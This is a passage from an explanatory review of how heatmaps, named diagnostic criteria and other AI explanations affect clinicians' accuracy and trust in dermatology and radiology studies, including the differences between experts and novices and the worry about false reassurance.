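The test should also include metastases the AI missed, and it should count the errors the AI prevented separately from those it caused. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) counts them separately in a crossover study of four pathologists who distinguished primary lung cancer from cancer that had spread to the lung. It compares each pathologist's answers with and without the AI and records which cancers the AI helped the pathologist classify correctly and which it led them to misclassify.

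## Heatmaps and marked features in dermatology

A dermatologist who finds a suspicious dark spot on a patient's skin has to decide whether to remove it. It could be a melanoma, which causes most deaths from skin cancer, or a harmless mole, or nevus. She examines it with a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that cuts glare from the skin's surface and reveals the pigment underneath. Like the pathologists who classified liver tumours, she already knows where the lesion is, so a heatmap that highlights it may add little.

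But dermatologists have names for the features that distinguish melanomas from moles. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, compiled a list of these criteria for an AI system. Several come in pairs:

| Feature | Suggests melanoma | Suggests a mole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines radiating from the edge | Only along part of the edge | All the way around |
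| Lines on a palm or sole | On the ridges of the skin | In the furrows |
| Blood vessels | Several different shapes | All of one shape |
| Overall pattern | An off-centre area without structure | One pattern in one colour, or a symmetrical arrangement |

An AI system that detects these criteria can show the name of each one as well as its location, which gives the dermatologist something specific to check.

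### Four kinds of help

Earlier research had shown that the form of an AI's output can determine whether it helps. For *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. They diagnosed sets of 28 images, four from each of seven categories, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help.

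| Help | What appeared on the screen | Average time to answer | Did accuracy improve? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI probabilities | A probability for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | Yes, from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| AI malignancy score | One probability that the lesion was malignant | 5.2 seconds | No |
| Similar images | The closest matches for each diagnosis in a database | 16.5 seconds | No |
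| Human votes | How often earlier participants had chosen each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | Yes |

The malignancy score didn't fit the task. Three of the seven categories counted as malignant, so a participant who saw a score of 84% still had to work out which of the three the lesion belonged to. The score might have helped more if participants had been deciding whether to do a biopsy. The similar images offered real evidence, but participants had to work out what the images had in common with the lesion, and over time they tended to ignore the images.

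With the AI's probabilities, the participants did about as well as the AI alone, which averaged 77.7% across the seven categories. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* later reported a similar result. Its 41 clinicians raised their accuracy from 69% to 80% with an AI's probabilities, and the AI alone got 81%. Clinicians in both studies could have done as well by always copying the AI's first choice. To do better than the AI, they would have needed to recognise when it was wrong, which explanations are supposed to help with.

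Tschandl and colleagues also tested wrong advice. For 155 participants, they altered the probabilities on some images so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis had the highest one. The typical participant gained 9.5 points with the AI's normal output and lost 6.3 points with the altered output. Because participants had answered alone first, we can attribute the loss to the advice more confidently than in the Johns Hopkins chest X-ray experiment. Participants at every level of experience were susceptible to the wrong advice.

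In a smaller test, 11 doctors reassessed lesions that they had examined in person and that had since been removed. Tschandl and colleagues didn't tell the doctors that they had seen these patients before. After seeing the AI's probabilities, the doctors changed their decision from removal to monitoring for 7 of 45 benign lesions, with no corresponding rise in cancers left in place.

### A diagnostic sign found with heatmaps

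Tschandl and colleagues used heatmaps for teaching, though not as one of the four kinds of help. In an earlier study, people had often misdiagnosed pigmented actinic keratoses, patches of sun-damaged skin that can develop into cancer, and this was one reason the AI outperformed them. The researchers wanted to know what the AI was using that people overlooked.

The researchers made Grad-CAM maps for every image in the training collection and compared the average activation in the lesion with that in the surrounding skin. For actinic keratoses, activation in the surrounding skin was 0.48 times that in the lesion, compared with 0.32 times for the other diagnoses. The maps couldn't show what in the surrounding skin mattered, but the researchers drew on medical knowledge to suggest that it was probably sun damage. Years of sun exposure cause actinic keratoses, so the skin around them is always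 sun-damaged too. People tend to concentrate on the lesion and miss this.

To test the idea, the researchers gave fourth-year medical students a 30-minute introduction to dermatoscopy and asked them to diagnose 25 images. The lecturer then told the students to look for sun damage around the lesion, and they repeated the test. Among 189 students, correct diagnoses of actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and correct diagnoses overall from 55.2% to 59.1%.

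No comparison group repeated the test without the tip, so practice may account for some of the gain. But practice should have helped with every diagnosis, and nearly all the improvement was in actinic keratoses. They made up 6 of the 25 images, so the 14.8-point gain on them accounts for about 3.6 points of the 3.9-point rise in the overall score. The students probably didn't just start answering "actinic keratosis" whenever they were unsure, because that would have lowered their scores on the other lesions.

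Sun-damaged skin could be a less reliable sign of actinic keratosis elsewhere. Almost a fifth of the images in the test collection came from a practice in Queensland, where patients typically have chronic sun damage. If many of the actinic keratoses came from there, sun-damaged skin would partly identify the clinic, as the metal token did for the pneumonia model at Mount Sinai. Unlike the token, sun damage is medically related to the disease.

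The researchers needed thousands of maps to find this pattern and then a separate experiment to show that it was useful to people. The students didn't use heatmaps during the test, so the result is evidence for using heatmaps in research, not for displaying them in the clinic.

### Named criteria tied to regions

*Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers that used explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen of them used image-based explanations, most often Grad-CAM, and eight used written explanations based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

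If a Grad-CAM map highlights the lower left of a lesion that the AI classifies as melanoma, a dermatologist may look there, find an irregular patch of pigment and conclude that the AI used it. But the AI might have used something else in the same area, such as a surgeon's pen mark. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap: the user has to guess why a region matters, and may guess whatever confirms her own view.

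Their system is designed to close the gap by detecting the criteria first. Fourteen dermatologists, who knew the correct diagnoses, went through 3,611 images of melanomas and moles, selected the criteria that applied and marked where each one appeared. The researchers trained a network to predict these criteria. The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma criteria.

This makes the advice easier to challenge. If the system reports grey patterns and an off-centre area without structure, but the dermatologist sees no grey, only one criterion is left, which isn't enough for a melanoma diagnosis under the system's own rule. With only a heatmap, rejecting one highlighted patch doesn't show what the diagnosis would have been without it.

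The locations come from Grad-CAM, but the researchers also trained the network to produce maps that match the dermatologists' marks. For one image, training minimises

$$L = L_C + 10\,L_A,\qquad L_A = 1-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{2A_cH_c}{A_c+H_c}.$$

Here $L_C$ is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong criteria, $A_c$ is the Grad-CAM map for criterion $c$, $H_c$ is the region the dermatologists marked for it, and $C$ is the number of criteria. The fraction is a Dice coefficient, so the second penalty shrinks as the map and the marked region overlap more.

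The result is a cross between an attribution map and an output overlay. The software calculates it from the network's gradients, but the network has learned where experts expect the colour to be. On new images, the overlap with clinicians' marks was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary classifier. This overlap is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it would be for a normal Grad-CAM map, because the developers trained the network to match experts' marks. They also scrambled the highlighted pixels to see how much the system's scores changed, and concluded that the explanations were faithful.

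The extra training didn't reduce the system's balanced accuracy, which was 81%, against 80% for the ordinary classifier. The training also made the maps concentrate far more on the lesion and less on the surrounding skin. Chanda and colleagues wanted this because the surrounding skin doesn't help to tell a melanoma from a mole. But a network trained this way on actinic keratoses might never have led anyone to the sun damage around them. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that following human criteria may prevent the AI from finding patterns that people don't know about.

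The choice of named criteria is also partly subjective. When two clinicians explained their diagnosis of the same image, the overlap between the criteria they chose averaged only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between a clinician and the system was almost the same, at 0.27. A dermatologist may therefore reject a criterion that a colleague would accept, so her disagreement with the system doesn't prove that the system is wrong.

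The display used outlines instead of a rainbow-coloured heatmap. Two dermatologists who advised on the design said the colours hid the lesion, so they had to keep switching to the plain image. Next to the outlines, the screen listed each criterion and showed whether the evidence for it was strong.

### More trust, but little more accuracy

In the 2024 study, 116 participants, nearly all dermatologists or dermatologists in training, each read 15 images three times. They first worked alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and the explanations. The sessions were at least two weeks apart.

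Average balanced accuracy was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanations as well. The rise of 0.9 points from adding the explanations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Between the second and third sessions, 52 participants improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

Two opposing effects partly explain the small change in accuracy. The participants agreed with the AI 79.5% of the time with explanations and 77.1% of the time without them. They also accepted more of its wrong diagnoses (67.9%, up from 63%), although that increase wasn't statistically significant. If the AI was wrong on 19% of the images, as its balanced accuracy suggests, the participants gained about 1.5 correct diagnoses per 100 images by following good advice more often and lost about 0.9 by following bad advice more often.

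Their attitudes changed more clearly. Chanda and colleagues report that the explanations raised participants' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by 18%. Both increases were statistically significant, but the percentages make them look larger than they were. On the study's ten-point scales, average confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, or roughly 3.5% each. The researchers probably averaged the percentage changes for individual images, which exaggerates gains because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100% but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only 50%.

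The participants also didn't adjust their trust to the strength of the evidence. Their average trust was 6.95 when the system reported strong evidence for at least one criterion and 6.96 when it didn't. Their trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the diagnosis. Across the two sessions with AI, it averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed.

The explanations for moles were particularly weak. The most common was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma, because one of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had chosen it for most moles. Many participants disagreed with this explanation, and it gave them no visible feature to check.

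### The eye-tracking study

The same group obtained a better result in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, while seeing the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images again, this time with the AI's explanation as well. Webcams tracked the eye movements of about two-thirds of them, and the other 25 wore a dedicated eye tracker.

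Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis to 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013), or about one more correct diagnosis for every 36 images. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The increase was 3.2 percentage points in the webcam group and 2.3 in the smaller group, where it wasn't statistically significant.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations helped more this time. The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, whereas participants in 2024 also had to rate their confidence and trust for each image. The dermatologists saw only the criterion that the system was most confident about, which was easier to take in and more likely to be correct. The AI's balanced accuracy was also higher, at 86.5% instead of 81%.

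The AI's higher accuracy alone can't explain much of the difference, because the dermatologists saw the same AI diagnoses in both sessions. It does mean that extra agreement with the AI leads to fewer errors. If explanations had changed how often people followed right and wrong advice by the same amounts as in 2024, the more accurate AI would have raised the benefit of explanations from about 0.6 points to about 0.9, still far below 2.8.

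The change that improved the AI also weakened the link between its diagnosis and its explanation. To train on images without marked criteria, the researchers gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the criteria. A dermatologist who rejects a criterion can therefore no longer work out what the diagnosis should have been. If the simpler display did cause the gain in accuracy, it did so without letting dermatologists check the system's reasoning in this way.

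The two studies' results may also be more similar than their p-values are. Among dermatologists whose accuracy changed, 60% improved in the 2024 study and 63% in the 2025 study. A rough calculation from the published results gives an effect between a loss of 1 point and a gain of 3 in 2024, and between gains of about 0.5 and 5 points in 2025. These ranges overlap, so chance could explain the difference.

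The studies aren't fully independent either. Both offered participants credit as collaborators, and more than 30 names appear in both lists. Many of the dermatologists in the later study therefore probably had used the earlier system and knew what its criteria and outlines meant.

### The order of the sessions

The larger problem is that all participants saw the explanations last, as in the glioma study. In the eye-tracking study, a practice effect of 2.8 points would explain the whole result.

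Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That research was on radiology, but dermatologists may well forget moles just as easily. Practice with the task and the AI could still help dermatologists who remember no particular lesion. The dermatologists could also have been more careful in one session than in the other, as Chanda and colleagues acknowledge.

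Participants in the 2024 study also saw the explanations last and gained only 0.9 points, which is some evidence that practice wasn't the main cause. But they had already read the images twice, so they may have got most of the benefit of practice before seeing the explanations.

Neither study had a group that saw a bare heatmap, or the named criteria without outlines. The benefit in 2025, if it is real, could therefore come entirely from the named criteria. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026), a paper about outlining skin lesions, cites a study of 76 dermatologists as showing that heatmaps made their diagnoses more accurate. The citation apparently refers to the eye-tracking study, in which the dermatologists saw a named criterion with an outline rather than a bare heatmap.

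### What the gaze data show about effort

The researchers counted fixations, the short pauses the eyes make on one point. Dermatologists made more of them when their diagnosis differed from the AI's:

| | Fixations when they agreed | Fixations when they disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

When dermatologists disagreed with the AI, they made about 38% more fixations than when they agreed if it gave no explanation, and 36% more if it gave one, so the explanations didn't make disagreements quicker to resolve. Chanda and colleagues interpret the additional fixations as mental effort. But a difficult lesion can cause both long inspection and disagreement, so the dermatologists might have looked at these images longer even without the AI.

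The explanations added two or three fixations per image, or about a second of looking. Some increase was inevitable because the screen contained more to read. The counts don't show whether the dermatologists used the extra time to compare the criterion with the lesion.

Combining data from the two eye trackers also gave the misleading impression that explanations make hard cases less demanding. In the combined data, dermatologists looked longer at difficult images when they had only the diagnosis, but not when they also had the explanation. Within each group, however, the link between difficulty and fixations remained when the explanations appeared, and in the group with the dedicated eye tracker it was about as strong as before. The webcams recorded less than half as many fixations as the dedicated device, so averages across both groups are hard to interpret.

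### Newer studies and darker skin

Several recent papers propose other ways to explain an AI's output on skin lesions but give little evidence about diagnostic accuracy. *SketchXplain* (2026) turns the signs of melanoma into simple drawings and tests them on skin lesions in a qualitative study. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses the data from Chanda's 2024 participants. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby and colleagues (2025) showed experts a saliency map and the criteria an AI had detected, with a slider for changing each criterion. That design could test whether people benefit from correcting an explanation, but each expert diagnosed only ten images, too few to measure a small change in accuracy.

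Dermatologists commonly classify skin from type I, which is very pale and always burns, to type VI, which is deeply pigmented. Tschandl and colleagues tested the four kinds of help with a collection in which about four-fifths of the images came from Vienna and Queensland. Patients in Vienna mainly had types I to III, and those in Queensland typically had type I or II. The other images came from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina and were included to make the skin types more diverse. In the test with 11 doctors, only 1.2% of patients had type IV skin, and none had type V or VI.

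The 2024 melanoma study used images from a public collection and reports the patients' age and sex but not their skin type. A separate German study of melanoma AI in patient care, *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, states that its results may not apply to skin types V and VI, which were underrepresented.

This gap affects the explanations as well as the diagnoses. Sun damage around a lesion is harder to see on dark skin, so the sign that helped the students may be less useful for these patients. People with dark skin also have a larger share of their melanomas on the palms and soles, where dermatologists check whether the lines of pigment follow the ridges or the furrows. A system trained mostly on pale patients may have had few examples of these patterns in its training data, and could name or outline them wrongly even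 if it explains other melanomas well.

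## How effects differ between experts and novices

Researchers who compare experts with novices may sort people by specialty, years of practice or measured skill at the task, and these can produce different rankings. For example, an emergency physician with twenty years' practice may be worse at reading chest X-rays than a radiologist who qualified last year. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a study of lung cancer, describes two radiologists who used an AI's help. The one with 26 years' experience became significantly more accurate. The one with 15 years' experience did not, but was the better reader to begin with. The expert therefore gained more if expertise is measured by years of practice, but the novice gained more if it is measured by skill.

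Either novices or experts could plausibly gain more from a heatmap. Novices make more mistakes, so they have more to gain from correct AI advice. If a novice would get 60 of 100 cases right alone and an expert 85, perfect advice could add 40 correct diagnoses for the novice but only 15 for the expert. A heatmap that makes people more willing to accept advice should therefore help novices more when the advice is right. But heatmaps are also supposed to help people judge the advice, which takes knowledge. A radiologist who sees colour over a fold of skin can recognise the fold, while an emergency physician may mistake it for the edge of a collapsed lung. This suggests that experts should gain more, especially when the advice is wrong.

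### Arrows on chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared radiologists with physicians in internal or emergency medicine. They analyzed results from 222 physicians in the US and Canada, a little under half of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays online with the help of written findings and a suggested diagnosis, which was always correct. On a random half of the X-rays, arrows also pointed to the area that supposedly determined the diagnosis. A senior radiologist had prepared both the advice and the arrows, but the researchers told about half of the physicians that the advice came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

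The analysis excluded one X-ray because it was normal and had nothing to point at, and another because a technical fault had removed its arrows. On the remaining six, the arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120).

It is tempting to conclude that arrows help non-radiologists and don't help radiologists. But each p-value compares one group's gain with zero, and neither compares the two gains with each other. The gains differ by 2.25 points. Working back from the p-values, the standard errors of the two gains are about 2.8 and 2.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is

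$$\sqrt{2.8^2+2.2^2}\approx 3.6.$$

The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about 9 points in the non-radiologists' favour to about 5 points in the radiologists' favour. A proper test would need a term for the interaction between arrows and specialty, which the published statistical model lacks. Gaube and colleagues had hoped to recruit 128 physicians in each group and acknowledge that they could have missed small effects, particularly in comparisons between the groups.

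The comparison also depends on whether one measures the gain in percentage points or as a share of errors removed. Suppose that, without arrows, the non-radiologists were right 80% of the time and the radiologists 90%. A gain of 5.66 points would remove 28% of the non-radiologists' errors, but a gain of 3.41 points would remove 34% of the radiologists' errors. The arrows also seemed to help radiologists substantially on the hardest of the six X-rays, where even they had room to improve.

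A more serious limitation is that "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the suggested diagnosis. The physicians could accept the suggestion, accept it with a slight change, or reject it and give another diagnosis. Because the suggestion was always right, someone who accepted every one without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped the non-radiologists notice findings they would have overlooked, or may only have made them more likely to accept the suggestion. In the second case, arrows supporting a wrong diagnosis would have done harm. Gaube and colleagues expect that their participants would have struggled to reject wrong advice, since physicians in their earlier experiment with the same X-rays often failed to do so.

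The arrows may also have helped less when physicians believed the advice came from an AI. In the published model, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.3 when the advice was attributed to a radiologist, but only by about 1.3 when it was attributed to the AI. This difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.139).

Specialty predicted accuracy much better than years of practice did. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.2 times as high for radiologists as for non-radiologists, while each additional year of experience made no detectable difference. The non-radiologists, who were classed as novices, had practised slightly longer on average, 10.8 years against 9.5.

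### When the AI sounds sure of itself

The Johns Hopkins experiment compared boxes with typical images of the suggested disease and tested whether the effect depended on specialty. It also varied the AI's stated confidence at random between 65% and 94%. The table shows the odds of a correct diagnosis with boxes divided by the odds with typical images when the AI's advice was right, calculated from the published coefficients.

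| | AI claimed 65–79% confidence | AI claimed 80–94% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-radiologists | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Radiologists | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Only the ratios of 5.1 and 3.1 were statistically significant. Boxes helped non-radiologists when the AI reported fairly high confidence, and radiologists when it reported lower confidence. Averaged over the two confidence levels, the ratio is about 2.3 for both groups, so specialty seems to have affected when the boxes helped more than how much they helped overall.

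The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence particularly swayed the non-radiologists, and that the radiologists were especially sceptical of comparison images when the AI's stated confidence was low. But the boxes were also tighter when the stated confidence was higher, so the non-radiologists may have responded to the more precise location rather than the percentage. The evidence for the pattern is only moderate (p = 0.04 after correction for multiple tests) and comes from eight X-rays.

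### Years of practice and measured skill

The two melanoma studies by Chanda and colleagues had conflicting results on which dermatologists gain more from seeing an AI's explanation as well as its diagnosis. In the 2024 study, the gain was larger for dermatologists who used a dermatoscope more often, which is the best evidence that experts benefit more from explanations. In the 2025 study, the gain had almost no correlation with years of experience (−0.08 among 61 dermatologists).

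Chanda and colleagues think the different measures may explain the conflict. Someone can work in dermatology for a decade and rarely use a dermatoscope, so frequency of use is probably a better guide to skill at this task than years of experience. But the 2025 result is imprecise because it comes from only 61 people. The true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.3 and 0.2, so a modest advantage in either direction is possible.

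In the eye-tracking data, more experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations on an image, both when they saw only the AI's diagnosis (a correlation of −0.44 between experience and fixations) and when they also saw its explanation (−0.31). They probably find the important features faster, so they may learn less from having those features pointed out.

The largest study of individual differences is *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), which covered 140 radiologists, 324 patient cases and 15 chest conditions. It tested the effect of the AI's predictions, not of heatmaps. Each radiologist estimated the probability of each condition with and without the AI, and the researchers measured how much the AI improved their accuracy. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited. Less accurate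 radiologists did not consistently gain more either, and whether the AI was right mattered far more than any of these characteristics.

That second finding is surprising, partly because weak readers can appear to gain more even when they don't. Suppose a radiologist's true accuracy is $s$ and the AI adds $g$ points for everyone. Her score without the AI is $s+e_1$ and her score with it is $s+g+e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are good or bad luck with the cases. Her measured gain is

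$$(s+g+e_2)-(s+e_1)=g+e_2-e_1.$$

If a radiologist has bad luck in the first reading, without the AI, her starting score falls and her measured gain rises by the same amount. On 30 yes-or-no cases, a radiologist whose true accuracy is 70% will often score 8 points above or below that by chance. Some of the radiologists who look weakest will therefore seem to improve most, even if the AI helps everyone equally. Researchers can avoid this by measuring skill on one set of cases and the gain on another. The same problem could explain why only the weaker of the two lung-cancer readers improved.

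### Who gives way in a disagreement

Studies that include real beginners usually find that beginners gain more from correct advice. In the dermatology experiment by Tschandl's team, which showed people an AI's probabilities, the least experienced participants improved most. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 33 ophthalmologists in China, who diagnosed 154 retinal photographs. They first chose one of 21 conditions on their own. They then saw the AI's five most likely diseases, five most likely lesions and heatmaps, and could change their answer.

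The trainees, graduate students with less than three years' clinical experience, improved from 51.5% to 75.5% accuracy. The published gains for the three more senior groups are 26.6%, 19.9% and 14.1%. These seem to be relative to each group's starting accuracy, so the gains would be roughly 15, 12 and 9 percentage points. All four groups finished with accuracy between 72% and 76%.

When the AI's first choice differed from their own, trainees changed their diagnosis 75.4% of the time and experts 42.6%. Changing their diagnosis less often doesn't seem to have helped the experts, who ended up no more accurate than the trainees. Across all the ophthalmologists, those who kept a diagnosis rejected a suggestion that could have corrected a mistake 19.5% of the time, and rightly rejected a wrong suggestion only 3.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues don't break these figures down by seniority, but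 experts kept their diagnoses most often and may account for many of the missed corrections.

The heatmaps always appeared with the two lists, so the study can't show whether they contributed to the trainees' larger gain. A trainee could have reached about the same accuracy by copying from the list of diseases. The ophthalmologists rated the heatmaps slightly more useful than either list (4.14 out of 5 against 4.03), but such ratings have predicted accuracy poorly.

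AI doesn't always close the gap between junior and senior clinicians. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that junior clinicians using AI still performed worse than senior clinicians using AI, after adjustment for scan type. This compares their final performance, so juniors could still have improved more than seniors. Another meta-analysis, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists reading three-dimensional mammograms.

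The first prediction, that novices gain more from correct advice, therefore holds reasonably well for the AI's answer, at least when the novices are students or trainees, but much less well among qualified radiologists. There is no good evidence that adding a map or mark to correct advice helps novices more than experts. The difference in the arrow study could easily be chance, boxes helped both specialties about equally at Johns Hopkins, and in dermatology the one clear correlation was that frequent users of the dermatoscope gained more.

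### Students and radiographers with a poor AI

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who looked for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. They judged each image without AI help, then judged it again with a Grad-CAM heatmap. Unusually, they saw the AI's answer (normal or abnormal) and its confidence only after the heatmap. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

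| | Accuracy alone | With the heatmap | With the heatmap and the AI's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI was right, its complete feedback improved accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, 13.0 points for students and 14.7 for radiographers. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points for students and 4.3 for radiographers. The heatmap alone helped neither group much. In examinations with an abnormality, accuracy across both groups fell significantly after the heatmap appeared, then recovered when the AI gave its answer.

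Students reported changing their minds more often than radiographers did, both after seeing heatmaps (23.5% compared with 14.3%) and after seeing the AI's answers (32.7% compared with 19.3%). These differences were statistically significant, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

The accuracy figures are also uncertain for other reasons. Each person saw only three examinations, and the figures for wrong AI answers come from just 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. Forty of the 94 participants used a mobile phone, on which a fine fracture may not be visible. That may be why both groups' initial accuracy was so close to 50%, theccuracy expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. People who are guessing have little reason to resist advice, so both students and radiographers might have accepted fewer wrong AI answers at a proper workstation.

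### Experience and wrong advice

Experience makes a larger difference in the experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The 27 radiologists fell into three groups, and the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
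| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost equally well when the AI's advice was right, but differed more when it was wrong. In a clinic with a very accurate AI, a supervisor who looked only at overall results might not notice which radiologists could still read a mammogram without it.

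The most experienced radiologists probably did better partly because they followed the wrong advice less often. They may also have been likelier to get these cases right on their own, but none of the radiologists rated the mammograms without advice. If all the groups had followed wrong advice equally often and otherwise relied on their own judgement, the most experienced radiologists would have to be 2.3 times as accurate on their own as the least experienced (45.5 divided by 19.8), for example 80% against 35%, which seems unlikely. When the AI suggested too high a category, the inexperienced radiologists were significantly more inclined to follow it than either of the other groups.

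All the radiologists had a heatmap available, so the experiment can't show whether heatmaps contributed to the experts' advantage. Pesapane's team in Milan did compare advice with and without heatmaps, and the less experienced radiologists improved more. AuntMinnieEurope reports that juniors followed 41.7% of the altered recommendations without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. For the most experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 30.0% to about one in six.

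The juniors followed 13 fewer wrong recommendations with heatmaps and the seniors about 8 fewer, but this is weak evidence against the idea that only experts can use a heatmap to reject bad advice. Each group had only two radiologists, who together made 60 decisions about wrong recommendations in each condition, so one unusually cautious person could account for the difference of five. Everyone also used the heatmaps last, and the juniors, who had trusted the AI more, had more trust to lose after a session with many AI errors.

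The juniors in Milan may also have needed less skill to use the maps than they would with real ones, because the researchers had probably left the maps unaltered. A junior could benefit from looking again at the highlighted area without having to judge whether the model had misread it. If the model raised a false alarm, the junior would need enough skill to recognise the highlighted tissue as normal.

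Specialists may be better at noticing bad advice. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than incorrect advice on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with a difference of 0.39 points for the other physicians. Every participant had a box or a comparison image to look at, so the radiologists may have spotted the errors from the X-ray itself.

The second prediction is therefore only partly supported. Experts generally do better than novices when the advice is wrong, though faulty AI still misled specialists in all these fields. No study has shown that heatmaps increase the experts' advantage, and the only direct comparison, with six radiologists, suggests they slightly reduce it. The advantage more likely comes from experts' ability to read the image without help.

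## The argument that explanations give false reassurance

Most of the experiments on heatmaps appeared after 2021. In that year, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam had already argued that explanations of this kind offer doctors false hope. They objected to one use in particular, in which a clinician looks at a heatmap to decide whether to trust the AI's answer about the patient in front of her. Their argument comes down to five claims:

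1. A heatmap shows where in the image the model found its evidence, but not what the evidence was or why it counted.
2. The clinician fills this gap with a reason of her own, usually the one that would have convinced her.
3. The map may also misrepresent the model, so even the location can be wrong.
4. A heatmap therefore can't justify trusting the AI's answer about a particular patient.
5. Trust should rest on thorough testing of the model, including tests at hospitals that played no part in its training.

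We can tell from how software calculates a heatmap that it shows only locations. Experiments are needed to find out whether clinicians invent reasons for the highlighted locations, and how often heatmaps misrepresent models.

### One patch, several reasons

Ghassemi and colleagues use the example of a chest X-ray that a model has labelled as pneumonia, with the brightest part of the heatmap over one lung. That patch might cover a hazy area that any radiologist would take for infection, along with part of the heart's border, a large blood vessel, and a faint texture that the X-ray machine leaves on its images. The model could have used any of these, and the radiologist would see the same patch. The haze would be a sound basis for the label. But if the model used the texture, it may have learned to pick out the portable machine used for the sickest patients, and its accuracy could collapse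 when the hospital buys a new one.

In each cell, a class activation map adds together the contributions of the features the network has learned to detect. Those features are the closest thing in the calculation to reasons, but the map does not show which of them produced the cell's value. A cell could have a value of 2 because a feature that responds to hazy lung has a value of 4 and a weight of 0.5, or because a feature that responds to the texture the machine gives the image has the same value and weight. Software could display each feature separately, but a network may have hundreds of them, and someone would have to work out what each one responds to.

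The best objection is that the location a heatmap highlights sometimes shows, or nearly shows, the reason for the model's output. If a small highlighted patch covers a single nodule in an otherwise clear lung, the patch contains little else the model could have used. If it covers a metal marker in the corner, nothing there could be a medically sound reason for the output. The claim that heatmaps don't reveal a model's reasons is strongest for blurred maps over crowded anatomy, and for tasks such as grading a brain tumour, where the surgeon already knows the location.

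### The reason the reader supplies

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that explanations produced after the fact give users "ersatz understanding". Users think they understand the model better but have learned little about how it works. The researchers also argue that people are prone to narrative fallacies, in which they combine an explanation with what they already believe to form a convincing but wrong story.

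Medicine has a long record of plausible explanations that proved false. Surgeons used to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong. Doctors also expected high doses of beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, until a trial stopped early because people taking the supplement were developing the disease more often than those who were not.

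There is some direct evidence that clinicians read meaning into heatmaps. For example, the pathologists in Augsburg rated Grad-CAM highly even though one of its displays was inverted. But heatmaps barely affected the neurosurgeons' answers or their trust in the AI, which suggests the maps did little to reassure them. The experiments so far provide much stronger evidence that heatmaps offer little protection against wrong advice than that they make clinicians worse at rejecting it.

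### Maps that misrepresent the model

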